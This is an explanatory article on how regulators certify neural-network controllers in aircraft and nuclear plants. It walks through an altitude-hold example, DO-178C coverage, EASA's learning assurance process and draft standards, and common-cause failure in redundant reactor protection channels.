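# Certifying learned controllers in aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices, and testing whether operators understand system state

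## Certification, learned controllers and system state: the basic ideas

Aircraft, nuclear plants and many medical devices depend on controllers, the hardware or software that reads sensors and computes, often many times a second, what the machine should do next. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote a controller's rules. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from training on data or in a simulator, and is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Equipment whose failure could kill people generally needs a certificate or licence from an authority before it enters service, and the authorities built their methods around controllers that somebody wrote and could explain line by line. Learned controllers are harder to explain this way, and they also make it harder for pilots, reactor operators and clinicians to know what their equipment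 is doing, as the authorities expect them to.

### A controller that holds altitude

LibreTexts' *Fundamentals of control*, an open textbook chapter, uses the example of an autopilot set to hold 10,000 feet. An altimeter measures the aircraft's actual height. The autopilot subtracts this from the height the pilot set (the reference), and the difference (the error) determines how far the nose should pitch up or down. The elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, moves to produce that pitch. The aircraft climbs or sinks, the altimeter measures the new height, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop, or feedback. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois call the aircraft the plant, the elevator the actuator, and the rule that maps sensor signals to actuator signals the control law.

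A very simple control law for altitude might read:

pitch command (degrees) = 0.02 × altitude error (feet) − 0.05 × climb rate (feet per second)

The numbers are illustrative. If the aircraft is 100 feet low and flying level, the law commands 2 degrees nose-up. A little later, when it is 50 feet low and climbing at 20 feet per second, the two terms cancel. The command drops to zero, and the aircraft starts to level off before it reaches its target. Without the second term, it could keep overshooting the target, first one way and then the other. An engineer can justify both numbers, and can add and justify a third, such as a 10-degree limit on pitch.

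A neural network can replace the formula. It takes in altitude error, climb rate and perhaps airspeed, and outputs a pitch command, so the loop looks the same from outside. The network is made of layers of small units, most commonly rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero otherwise. In symbols, its output is max(0, w·x + b). A modest network with three inputs, two layers of 64 ReLUs and one output has 4,481 weights and constants.

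The structure of a ReLU network matters for proving anything about it. For any set of sensor readings, some units are on and the rest output zero. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network reduces to a formula of the same type as the hand-written law, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results plus a constant. In another flight condition, other units switch on and a different formula applies. The network is therefore a set of simple control laws that join at the edges of the regions where each applies. With 128 units there could in principle be 2^128 on-off patterns, though a real network uses far fewer.

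Anyone with the network's file can read all 4,481 numbers and work out the response to any input, but the reason for each number is missing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) identifies this problem in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. In ordinary engineering, a designer derives detailed requirements from broader ones and justifies each step. When training produces the implementation, it can't be traced back to requirements in this way, because no requirement explains why a given weight has its value.

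### Two ways to train, and when training stops

In supervised learning, the network learns from examples with correct answers. For the altitude task, engineers could record many hours of good flying by pilots or an existing autopilot, pairing each set of sensor readings with the pitch command that followed. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average squared difference between the network's output and the recorded command.

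In reinforcement learning, the network learns from a score instead of copying right answers. It flies a simulated aircraft, and a formula written by the designers scores the result, for instance by subtracting points for altitude error and abrupt pitching. Training adjusts the weights to raise the total score over a whole flight.

The two methods tend to fail in different situations. A network that copies good pilots has seen few examples of what to do 800 feet below the target altitude, because good pilots are rarely there, but its own small mistakes can put the aircraft there. Reinforcement learning can explore bad situations freely, but the result is only as good as the simulator and the score. If the designers leave airspeed out of the score, the network may hold altitude well while the aircraft slows towards a stall. With either method, a reviewer needs to examine the training as well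 as the finished network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) writes in a conference paper that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. This idea leads to learning assurance, the planned and recorded control of data and training. The training method also affects which guidance applies. EASA first extended its AI guidance to reinforcement learning in a draft of June 2026, which was then still open for comment.

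The FAA roadmap distinguishes "learned" implementations, which stay fixed in operation, from "learning" ones, which keep adapting. Engineers can examine a fixed network before use, and if they retrain it on data from service, the new version goes through safety assurance again. Nobody can qualify each version of a network that adapts in flight, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The agency treats assuring a learning process as a lower-priority research topic and expected it to remain so for more than three years.

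A frozen altitude controller always gives the same output for the same input, but that output may not be sensible if neither the training nor the tests included the input. Developers must therefore state the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions within which they claim the controller works.

### What a certificate attests

A type certificate records a regulator's finding that an aircraft design complies with a published set of rules. The FAA grants it in the United States and EASA in the European Union. The manufacturer must show compliance through analysis and tests, and the regulator judges whether the evidence is sufficient. The finding covers the approved design, not the safety of a particular aircraft, and assumes that factories build the aircraft, crews fly it and mechanics maintain it by approved procedures. Nuclear regulators license plants, and medical authorities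 such as the US Food and Drug Administration clear or approve devices, under different rules but with a similar division of labour.

The central US rule for the systems of large aircraft is section 25.1309, which the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised along with other sections. The FAA explains how to comply in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which manufacturers may follow or replace with another acceptable method. Under the circular, the severity of a hazard determines the rigour required.

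The chain starts with a function, such as "hold altitude". The manufacturer asks what happens if the function stops and what happens if it misbehaves. If the autopilot disconnects in calm cruise with a loud warning, the pilot takes over and has slightly more to do, which looks like a minor failure condition. If the same autopilot pitches the nose hard down just above the runway, it could destroy the aircraft. One function can therefore produce several failure conditions of very different severity, and the manufacturer has to classify each. Severity determines how often the condition is allowed to occur and the assurance level, which is the rigour that the regulator expects in developing the component.

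| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slight rise in workload | About 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, crew no longer reliable, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
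| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion or less | A |

An appendix to the FAA circular gives the origin of the one-in-a-billion figure. In the 1960s, the British authority that certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in the design of systems. That made the rate for all such faults together one per ten million hours. In later requirements, British regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowed rate equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

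The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so meeting it ensures less about the safety of the whole aircraft than it seems to. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours. One failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet, and a hundred such conditions would produce about nine accidents. This is not a forecast, because most conditions should be well below the limit. The circular describes the values as aids to engineering judgement and accepts a calculated result up to three times the limit as close enough.

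Meeting the numerical target is not enough, because no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer believes it to be. The circular treats any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent, and this includes failures with a common cause. If one power surge can disable three autopilot computers, the loss of all three counts as a single failure. Three computers that run the same neural network raise a similar concern, since a wrong response to an unusual input would appear in all three at once.

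The circular distinguishes a failure, where something stops working as intended, from an error in requirements, design or implementation. Engineers can estimate the rate at which relays wear out, but a mistake in a control law is present from the first day and shows up only under certain conditions. In simple systems, testing every case can find such mistakes. The circular accepts that this may be impossible for complex systems, so it relies on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors. The required rigour rises with the severity of the consequences and is graded from level A to level E. A level A label on software means that its developers met the most demanding objectives, not that anyone measured a rate of one failure per billion hours.

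Hazard analysis still works fairly well for a learned controller, because it looks at what a function does to the aircraft, and a sudden nose-down command has the same consequences whether a formula or a network issued it. The circular makes a similar point about systems that warn of windshear, an abrupt change of wind. Their software may be complex, but one can sum up its potential failures as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the warning. Development assurance is harder to apply, because it depends heavily on tracing each piece of an implementation to a requirement, and the FAA roadmap concedes that existing software guidance is not adequate for learned implementations. The roadmap adds that a network's odd behaviours "may not be identified, or even identifiable". This somewhat weakens hazard analysis too, since one can list the harmful outputs without knowing which inputs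 will produce them.

### System state and situation awareness

Control engineers use "state" to mean physical quantities such as height, speed and pitch. In discussions of what an operator should know, "system state" has a broader meaning that covers what the system is doing, its mode and limits, and what it will do next. For example, the autopilot might be in altitude-hold mode with a target of 10,000 feet, using 7 of its permitted 10 degrees of pitch, and due to disconnect if it needs more than 10.

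The standard term for an operator's understanding of system state is situation awareness. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, uses the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting how they will develop.

A pilot can reach one level of awareness without reaching the next, as when ice builds up on the wings. The ice increases drag and slows the aircraft. The autopilot raises the nose to hold height, so the altimeter still reads 10,000 feet. At the first level, the pilot notices that the airspeed is falling and the nose is slowly rising. At the second, the pilot realises that the autopilot is sacrificing speed to hold height. Only a pilot at the third level has much time to act, because that pilot foresees that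 the autopilot will soon reach its pitch limit, disconnect and hand over an aircraft close to a stall.

A hand-written law helps the pilot here because its behaviour is easy to remember: it raises the nose up to 10 degrees and then stops. A network might respond differently at different speeds, with no short rule for the pilot to remember, and projection would probably suffer first. The National Academies report calls awareness of an AI system's status critical to overseeing it, and cites a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Because that count leaves out studies that found no link, it is decent evidence that awareness matters but weak evidence of how much.

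### Safe, explained, understood

Discussions of AI in critical systems often fail to distinguish three claims: that the system is safe, that it explains itself, and that its operator understands it. Safety concerns how the equipment behaves under stated conditions, explanation concerns the information it supplies, and understanding concerns what the operator grasps at a particular moment.

Any of them can hold without the others. An altitude controller may be safe even if its only display is a green light on the panel. In the iced aircraft, a screen could accurately display "nose raised because altitude was below target", but the pilot would learn nothing from it about the speed. A pilot may also understand exactly what is going wrong 200 feet above the ground but have no time to act.

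The National Academies report distinguishes two kinds of information that people often call explanation: display transparency, which shows in real time what the system is doing, and explainability, which gives the reasons for an output, mostly after the fact. The committee thought that operators under time pressure rely mainly on the display, while explanations help them build a better mental model for next time. The report also cites experiments in which explanations raised trust without giving people any meaningful new information, which risks over-reliance. Requiring explanations therefore does not by itself ensure understanding, and could even make matters worse. EASA lists assurance, explainability and human oversight as distinct themes but wants authorities to consider them together, and it warns that merely placing a human in the loop is not enough.

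Operator understanding becomes part of the safety case when a manufacturer argues that a failure is less severe because the pilot will notice it and respond. The FAA circular calls for the manufacturer to verify that the crew will recognise the indications and can reasonably be expected to act in time. Pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists review the claim, and in complex situations simulator or flight tests may have to confirm it. But according to the circular, putting numbers on the probability of crew error is "not currently considered feasible". So a safety argument that requires a failure probability of one in a billion for the equipment can depend, at a crucial step, on an unquantified judgement about people.

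That leaves two questions. What evidence could justify certifying a learned controller when requirements cannot be traced through the network to its behaviour? And if a rule says operators must understand a system's state, can anyone verify compliance with a test that a system could fail, when nobody agrees how to measure a good explanation?

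## Aircraft: from traceable code to controlled training

Most development assurance in civil aviation follows two industry documents. ARP4754, from the engineering society SAE International, covers aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA, covers the software inside them. EUROCAE, a European standards body, publishes equivalents of both. Neither document is law, but the FAA and EASA accept them as ways to show compliance, and manufacturers routinely follow them. Both rest on the assumption that engineers write down what software should do before they write the code. Training does not follow this order, and regulators have spent several years working out what should replace it.

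### How requirements reach the code

Under ARP4754, engineers begin with a function of the whole aircraft, such as holding a selected altitude. They divide the function among systems and write requirements for each. For the autopilot, these might include keeping the aircraft within 50 feet of the reference in calm cruise and never commanding more than 10 degrees of pitch. Engineers then divide the autopilot's requirements among items, which are individual pieces of hardware or software. At each step they must justify that the new requirements are correct and together satisfy those of the level above, which is called validation. Verification is the separate check that the finished article meets its requirements. A companion document, ARP4761, describes the hazard analysis that sets the assurance level.

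DO-178C takes over at the software item. Developers refine the requirements until they are detailed enough to code from, and then write the code. For the altitude law from the previous section, the code could be this short:

```
pitch = 0.02 * error - 0.05 * climb_rate
if pitch > 10:   pitch = 10
if pitch < -10:  pitch = -10
```

A reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its code and test. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, not the code. An aircraft 100 feet low in level flight should get a command of 2 degrees. At 800 feet low, the formula gives 16 degrees, so the limit should cut the command to 10. At 800 feet high, the command should be −10. Engineers also test how the system handles failed sensors and invalid inputs, which Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* stresses.

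Once the tests pass, developers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false, and at level A, each condition within a decision must also change the outcome on its own. The three tests above meet all these requirements because the code has only two decisions, with one condition each.

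Suppose a programmer had left in a fourth line, added for bench testing, that levels the nose whenever the airspeed reads zero. No requirement mentions this line, so no requirement-based test would trigger it, and the coverage measurement would show that it had not run. Structural coverage is valuable mainly because it finds unrequested code and untested behaviour. DO-178C sets more objectives at higher assurance levels, and someone other than the author must check more of them.

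### Why this breaks for a network

A network's code is also short, because every unit does the same arithmetic and then checks whether the total is positive. A programmer can write this as a few loops around a single decision. For the 4,481-number altitude network, one set of sensor readings runs every line and takes the decision both ways, provided at least one unit's total is positive and at least one is not. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, make the general point in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can produce 100% coverage of a neural network.

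The programmer could instead write out the 128 units as 128 separate decisions. Full coverage would then require switching each unit on once and off once, which might take only a handful of varied readings. Those tests would sample only a few of the network's on-off patterns. If someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, much the same tests would probably still achieve full coverage, because the weights determine the network's behaviour and coverage measures only the code around them.

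Tracing fails for a related reason. The requirement to stay within 50 feet applies to all 4,481 numbers together and can't be traced to any one of them. According to the FAA roadmap, the learned model itself takes the place of the low-level requirements. Below that point, engineers can still use ordinary methods to trace each line of code to the model's definition and show that the computer multiplies and adds correctly. The agency therefore splits the problem into a mathematical function, which needs new methods, and an implementation, which it describes as entirely traditional. DO-178C can still establish that the avionics computer runs exactly these 4,481 numbers, but not that the numbers meet the 50-foot requirement.

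The FAA and NASA have studied a scheme in which developers argue that a system has three "overarching properties". Intent means that the developers have correctly captured what the system should do, and correctness means that the system does it. Innocuity means that whatever else is in the implementation causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA regards innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. In ordinary code, coverage helps to establish innocuity by exposing stray lines. Developers lose that tool with a network, which has no stray lines but can still respond badly to some combination of readings that falls between the tests.

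The industry already knows about these gaps. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019, and SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a 61-page "statement of concerns", describes the gaps the committee found. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee concluded traditional assurance was not enough on its own. Both the committee and EASA chose to extend the assurance process to cover the data and the training.

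### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down the left side and tests running up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The aim is learning assurance, which EASA defines as showing that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model meets its requirements, works despite disturbances and performs well on data it has not seen. The steps below follow the account by Bezzecchi and colleagues, using the altitude controller as an example.

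Developers begin with the requirements and the operational design domain. For the altitude controller, the domain might be altitudes from 10,000 to 40,000 feet, airspeeds from 220 to 320 knots, and altitude errors of up to 1,000 feet. These limits are easy to state because the aircraft measures all three quantities. It is harder to set limits for ice, weight and turbulence, which change how the aircraft responds to a pitch command but are not inputs to the network. Developers who include icing in the domain need data from flights in icing conditions. If they leave it out, something or someone has to stop the crew from using the controller in ice.

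The data requirements cover completeness, accuracy and the correctness of the recorded answers. For example, dividing altitude error, climb rate and airspeed into 20 bands each gives 8,000 combinations, and distinguishing five aircraft weights and ice from no ice raises the total to 80,000. A hundred hours of recorded cruise at ten readings per second would give 3.6 million samples, but nearly all of them would fall in the few combinations where the aircraft is already close to its target. The developers would have to fill the rest from simulation or special test flights, explain which combinations are physically impossible, and justify the width of the bands. They also divide the data into sets for training, tuning and final testing, and must keep the final test set out of training.

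During training, developers record the data, software versions and settings that produced each version of the model, so that an auditor can trace a fault to its source. A developer who claims that the training process reliably yields a safe model must qualify the training tools, but EASA prefers applicants to base their safety argument mainly on checks of the frozen model.

That checking is the fourth step. Developers measure the model's performance on independent data, change its inputs slightly to see how far the output moves, and try abnormal conditions. EASA also wants quantified generalisation bounds, which are limits on how much worse the model could do on new data than in its tests. A simple version uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical result. With n independent test cases, the probability that the true share of bad commands exceeds the observed share by more than ε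 is at most exp(−2nε²). For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, ε is about 1.2 percentage points, so a developer who saw no bad commands could claim only that fewer than about 1.2% are bad. Sharper methods exist for the case of zero failures, but they also assume that the test cases are independent and that future flying resembles the test data. Flight data can easily violate both assumptions. For example, readings taken a tenth of a second apart are not independent.

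These weaknesses help explain why EASA sponsored MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), a research project on practical methods for generalisation, data completeness and representativeness, and robustness. The objective came before an agreed way to meet it, and in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper*, a guidance document from March 2024, EASA planned to fill in its accepted methods partly from MLEAP's results.

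The developers then implement the model on the aircraft's computer. Training usually uses powerful machines and high-precision numbers, while avionics hardware is slower and may store weights less precisely. If it stores them in steps of 1/64, a trained weight of 0.4137 becomes 26/64, or 0.40625. One such change is trivial, but each unit in the second layer adds up 64 weighted inputs, so the errors can accumulate. A unit whose total is close to zero may then switch on when it should have stayed off. The developers must document each conversion and show that it has not degraded the model.

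Finally, the developers verify the model on the target hardware. DO-178C still applies unchanged to the software, and DO-254 to the electronics, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm the model's fidelity by examining individual items. The developers have to compare the implemented model with the trained one after integration, then test the whole system against the original requirements. If the processor later changes, they have to check fidelity again, using an impact analysis to decide which evidence to reproduce.

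### A draft standard that stops at level C

The joint committee has been turning this process into a single standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. The draft introduces the "machine learning constituent", one or more models together with the data processing they need, which engineers assure as a unit at a level between the system and its ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), presented to an FAA meeting, describes the draft.

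The first issue covers only models that are trained by supervised learning and do not adapt in service, in aircraft with or without a crew and in air traffic systems. It applies up to level C, or the equivalent levels in air traffic control. If the hazard analysis gives a higher level, developers can't use the document at all. It excludes human factors and information security, which separate subgroups have taken up. The committee left reinforcement learning for a second issue.

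In August 2025 the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot. It planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026, but the publication date appears to have passed without a standard. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027, as is a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Because that report will only identify gaps, the committee probably won't publish usable guidance on reinforcement learning soon.

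The delay matters in Europe because EASA had hoped to rely on the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that the agency's main worry was whether ED-324 would be ready in time for its rulemaking under the EU's AI Act. In the end, EASA published its proposed rules first.

### European rules and American projects

EASA issued that proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications cover assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported from the agency's September 2026 conference that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

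The specifications are generic. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to write them into the rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA had not yet issued that proposal in September. An aircraft manufacturer therefore has a draft general framework but no final AI rule for its own domain.

EASA's Concept Papers fill the gap for now, as guidance without legal force. They are organised by how people and the system share the work. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are unrelated to assurance levels A to E. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2. The proposed Issue 03, of June 2026, adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and logic. Comments on it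 closed on 12 August, and EASA describes it as the last Concept Paper in its current plan.

EASA has confirmed that it already applies the papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements that a regulator sets for one project when the general rules do not fit. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. They also report that, for early applications, EASA ruled out learned components at assurance level A or B and allowed only supervised learning that finishes before the aircraft enters service.

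The FAA, by contrast, asked companies to bring projects before it had written a framework, and agreed the evidence for each in an "issue paper". The best-documented case is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs a lot of computing. Collins and the FAA placed it at level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins supplied the network's design and operational design domain, a description of the data and training, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that recorded how this evidence would satisfy the existing rules.

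Cofer, one of the three authors who describe the project as a success, works for Collins. The project is still evidence that an applicant and the regulator can agree on a method for a neural network. But it is close to the easiest possible case, because the network imitates a known calculation, so engineers can run the original algorithm on any input and compare the answers. They have no such reference for a network that copies human pilots or learns from a score.

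The status of the FAA's general policy is less clear. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency planned a draft policy statement and a draft policy memo for the end of that year, "certification position papers" on particular uses for early 2026, and advisory circulars with no date given. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. No consultation was therefore open on that date, but the FAA may have finished some of these documents earlier or dropped them. In June, the FAA-sponsored report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) was still recommending new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

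### What the altitude controller could do today

Whether a learned controller can be certified on a large passenger aircraft depends mostly on what happens when it is wrong. A full autopilot that holds altitude down to the runway can cause a catastrophe, so it needs design assurance level A. Neither EASA's initial limits nor the draft standard allows for that level, however good the controller's data is.

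Restricting the controller to cruise helps, but perhaps less than expected. With 10 degrees of pitch available, a sudden nose-down command at 35,000 feet could throw unbelted passengers against the ceiling. A few serious injuries would make the failure condition hazardous, which requires level B. To reach level C, the manufacturer would probably have to limit the pitch command to a degree or two and restrict how fast it can change. Conventional software outside the network could enforce those limits, but that software would then have to meet level B. EASA does not lower the network's level merely because it is one part of a larger system, so the manufacturer would need to show that the limits prevent serious injuries.

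| Version of the controller | Likely level | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests an altitude and the pilot decides | D | Within EASA's initial limits | Close precedent in the Collins project |
| Holds altitude in cruise with tightly limited pitch, trained on examples | C, if the hazard analysis supports it | Within the limits, under project-specific conditions | Issue paper for the project |
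| The same, trained by reinforcement learning | C, if the hazard analysis supports it | Outside the initial limits; covered only by draft guidance | Issue paper for the project |
| Holds altitude down to the runway | A | Outside the initial limits | No agreed method |

The levels in the table are estimates, because only a hazard analysis of a particular aircraft can determine them. An entry such as "issue paper" means that the FAA would discuss the project, not that approval is likely. The discussion could be long for a network with any direct control of the aircraft.

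Whether a learned controller can be certified can depend on the type of aircraft. For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA roadmap suggests that level D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control, because nobody is on board. A controller with the same 4,481 numbers might therefore be approved for a survey drone with level D evidence but not for an airliner. The FAA encourages this because it wants to gain experience where mistakes do less harm.

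### Is the ceiling in the right place?

EASA justifies its bar on levels A and B by citing the lack of operational experience with learned components and of accepted techniques for assuring them. The SAE and EUROCAE committee gives a similar reason for stopping at level C, which is to protect against the uncertainties of something new. If learning assurance misses a whole class of error, a level D function gives a pilot bad advice about cruise altitude, but a level A function could destroy aircraft before anyone understood why. Industry doesn't seem to object to moving slowly. The AIA, the trade association of US aerospace manufacturers, also wants regulators to start small and to add rules only where they find gaps.

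In 2024 the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. Regulators expect experience at low levels to justify higher ones, but this is the weaker part of the argument. Pilots can ignore a poor altitude suggestion without reporting it, so a clean service record for an advisory tool is little evidence about rare errors. Regulators should learn from this experience which evidence is practical to collect and where projects get stuck, but much less about whether a network will behave correctly in the one situation in a million flights that matters at level A.

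The FAA has a different complaint, that the draft standard concentrates on how developers work and pays too little attention to the model they deliver. In meetings with industry, the agency has listed six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and then demonstrate: precision against the modelling data, behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain, expected error in use, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small changes in input, and completeness of the data. As an example of sensitivity, a 10-foot altimeter error changes the hand-written law's pitch command by 0.2 degrees, or by less where the 10-degree limit cuts the command off. For the network, the change varies with flight conditions, and a developer could set a limit of, say, half a degree and test for it. Even complete records of data collection and training would not show whether the network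 meets that limit.

Some practitioners go further, including an interviewee in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* who argues that engineers should verify a feature "by its behavior and its effect on system safety, not by its implementation choice". Development assurance exists because nobody can test a complex system in every situation, and this argument, though attractive, overlooks that.

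Like the draft standard, DO-178C relies on process evidence, and aviation has done well with it. But developers who follow DO-178C produce a chain of reasons that a reviewer can challenge at any step, for example by showing that a line of code is wrong or that a requirement has no test. The W-shaped process instead produces well-documented data, a well-documented training run and a function that nobody can review line by line. Even if all the records are in order, the network may still pitch the aircraft the wrong way in some conditions, such as at 290 knots with ice on the wings.

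The committee's slides describe a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They also describe safety in machine learning as a matter of meeting performance thresholds and accepting some error. It is not obvious how both descriptions can hold. A network that gives good commands in 99.9% of tests meets a 99.9% threshold, but few engineers would call ordinary flight-control code correct if it failed one test in a thousand. At level C, the two descriptions can coexist because other parts of the aircraft can absorb an occasional error. At level A, the developers would have to say which one they mean.

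The FAA's list does not fully solve this either. The agency defines precision as how closely the network's output matches the expected output in the data. But a controller runs in a loop, where each command changes the next readings, so a bias of a fraction of a degree may be harmless in one condition and build into a steady climb in another. Only tests or analysis of the whole loop can show whether a network with low error against recorded pitch commands will hold altitude.

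A ceiling at level C looks reasonable for now, because neither the process evidence nor the statistical evidence extends much beyond that level. More process objectives are unlikely to raise it. Better data records can make a bad network less likely, but a case for level A would need evidence about what the network does across its whole operational design domain, including with readings that nobody thought to test.

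## Nuclear plants: independence, diversity and predictable response

Aviation regulators want evidence about the network itself, and nobody yet knows how to supply enough of it at level A. Nuclear engineers assume that any component may fail, and they design the plant so that something else limits the damage. Such a design can tolerate some errors from a network. But the backup only helps if it still works when the component fails, and two copies of the same network are likely to fail at the same time.

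### Control and protection

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, hot water from the core passes through a steam generator, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. A control system opens and closes a valve to keep enough of this feedwater in the steam generator. This is difficult because when the turbine suddenly draws more steam, the pressure falls and the bubbles in the boiling water expand, so the measured level rises even though the steam generator is losing water. A controller that reacts only to the level will close the valve when more water is needed. Conventional controllers avoid this by also measuring steam and feedwater flow, and a learned controller might regulate the level more smoothly.

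If the controller makes a serious error, the steam generator runs low on water and the core loses its main way of shedding heat. A separate protection system then trips the reactor, dropping neutron-absorbing rods into the core to stop the chain reaction within seconds. Radioactive decay still produces about 6% of full power just after a trip, so the protection system also starts backup feedwater pumps. The trip rule can be as short as "if the level is below the limit, shut down". Aircraft have no equivalent shutdown because their flight controls must keep working throughout the flight.

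The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards that many countries use to grade these systems. IEC 61226 puts each function in a category according to its role in safety. IEC 61513 sets requirements for the systems that perform the functions, in three classes, with the strictest requirements for class 1.

| Category | Role | Example | Lowest class allowed | Software standard |
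|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Principal role in preventing unacceptable consequences | Reactor trip, start of backup feedwater | 1 | IEC 60880 |
| B | Complements the category A functions | Control that keeps the plant within conditions the safety analysis assumes | 2 | IEC 62138 |
| C | Auxiliary or indirect role | Some monitoring and alarms | 3 | IEC 62138 |

Other functions fall outside the categories. American rules mainly distinguish safety-related equipment from everything else, and ordinary feedwater control usually counts as non-safety.

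### What a protection system has to do

The main US standard for nuclear protection systems is IEEE 603, which Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations have long incorporated. Its single-failure criterion requires the system to do its job despite any one failure inside it and any further failures that one causes. A typical design has four channels, each with its own level sensor, power supply and computer, and shuts down the reactor when any two channels signal a trip. The other three channels can still trip the reactor if one sticks, and a false alarm in one channel does not shut down the plant.

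This only works if the channels are independent, so IEEE 603 requires physical and electrical separation between them, and between the protection system and other systems. Suppose the feedwater controller shares a level sensor with a protection channel, and the sensor sticks at a high reading. The controller closes the valve because the steam generator appears too full, and the same reading keeps the channel from signaling a trip as the water runs out. Designers must provide other channels that can handle this combination. IEEE 603 also requires a protective action to run to completion once it starts, so that a brief recovery in the readings can't stop it partway.

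IEC 60880 covers the software for category A functions. It calls for simple programs with predictable response times and discourages features such as interrupts, which make timing depend on circumstances. A frozen network's timing is surprisingly predictable. The altitude controller with 4,481 parameters performs 4,352 multiplications whatever the readings are, so a processor that does a million multiplications a second always needs about 4.4 milliseconds for them.

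Predicting the output is much harder. A technician can check a conventional trip channel by slowly lowering a test signal and confirming that the channel trips at the right value. If a network combines 20 readings, the boundary between "trip" and "don't trip" is a surface in a 20-dimensional space, and the same test checks only one point on that surface.

### Failures that channels share

Redundancy protects against failures that affect one channel at a time, such as a worn relay. It does little against common-cause failure, which disables several channels together, as a power surge could do to three autopilot computers. Copies of a program also contain the same defects, and these can go unnoticed because a protection system may run for years, or its whole life, without having to act. Since the 1990s, the NRC has expected applicants with digital protection systems to analyse what would happen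 if a software defect disabled all the channels at once.

The effect on the numbers is large. Suppose a plant has two channels, either of which can trip the reactor, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that a share s of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable both. With p as the failure probability of one channel, the probability that both fail is

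s·p + ((1 − s)·p)²

When s is one tenth, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million, so shared failures make up almost all of the total.

| Share of failures in common | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 10% | 9,900 demands |
| 50% | 2,000 demands |
| All | 1,000 demands |

Adding a third identical channel would barely help. If a tenth of failures disable all three channels, the third improves the result by less than 1%.

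Two channels that run the same network could easily belong near the bottom of the table. In the same accident, both copies receive nearly the same inputs, so if one is wrong, the other usually will be too. Their sensors are separate, so small differences in the readings may occasionally make only one of them wrong.

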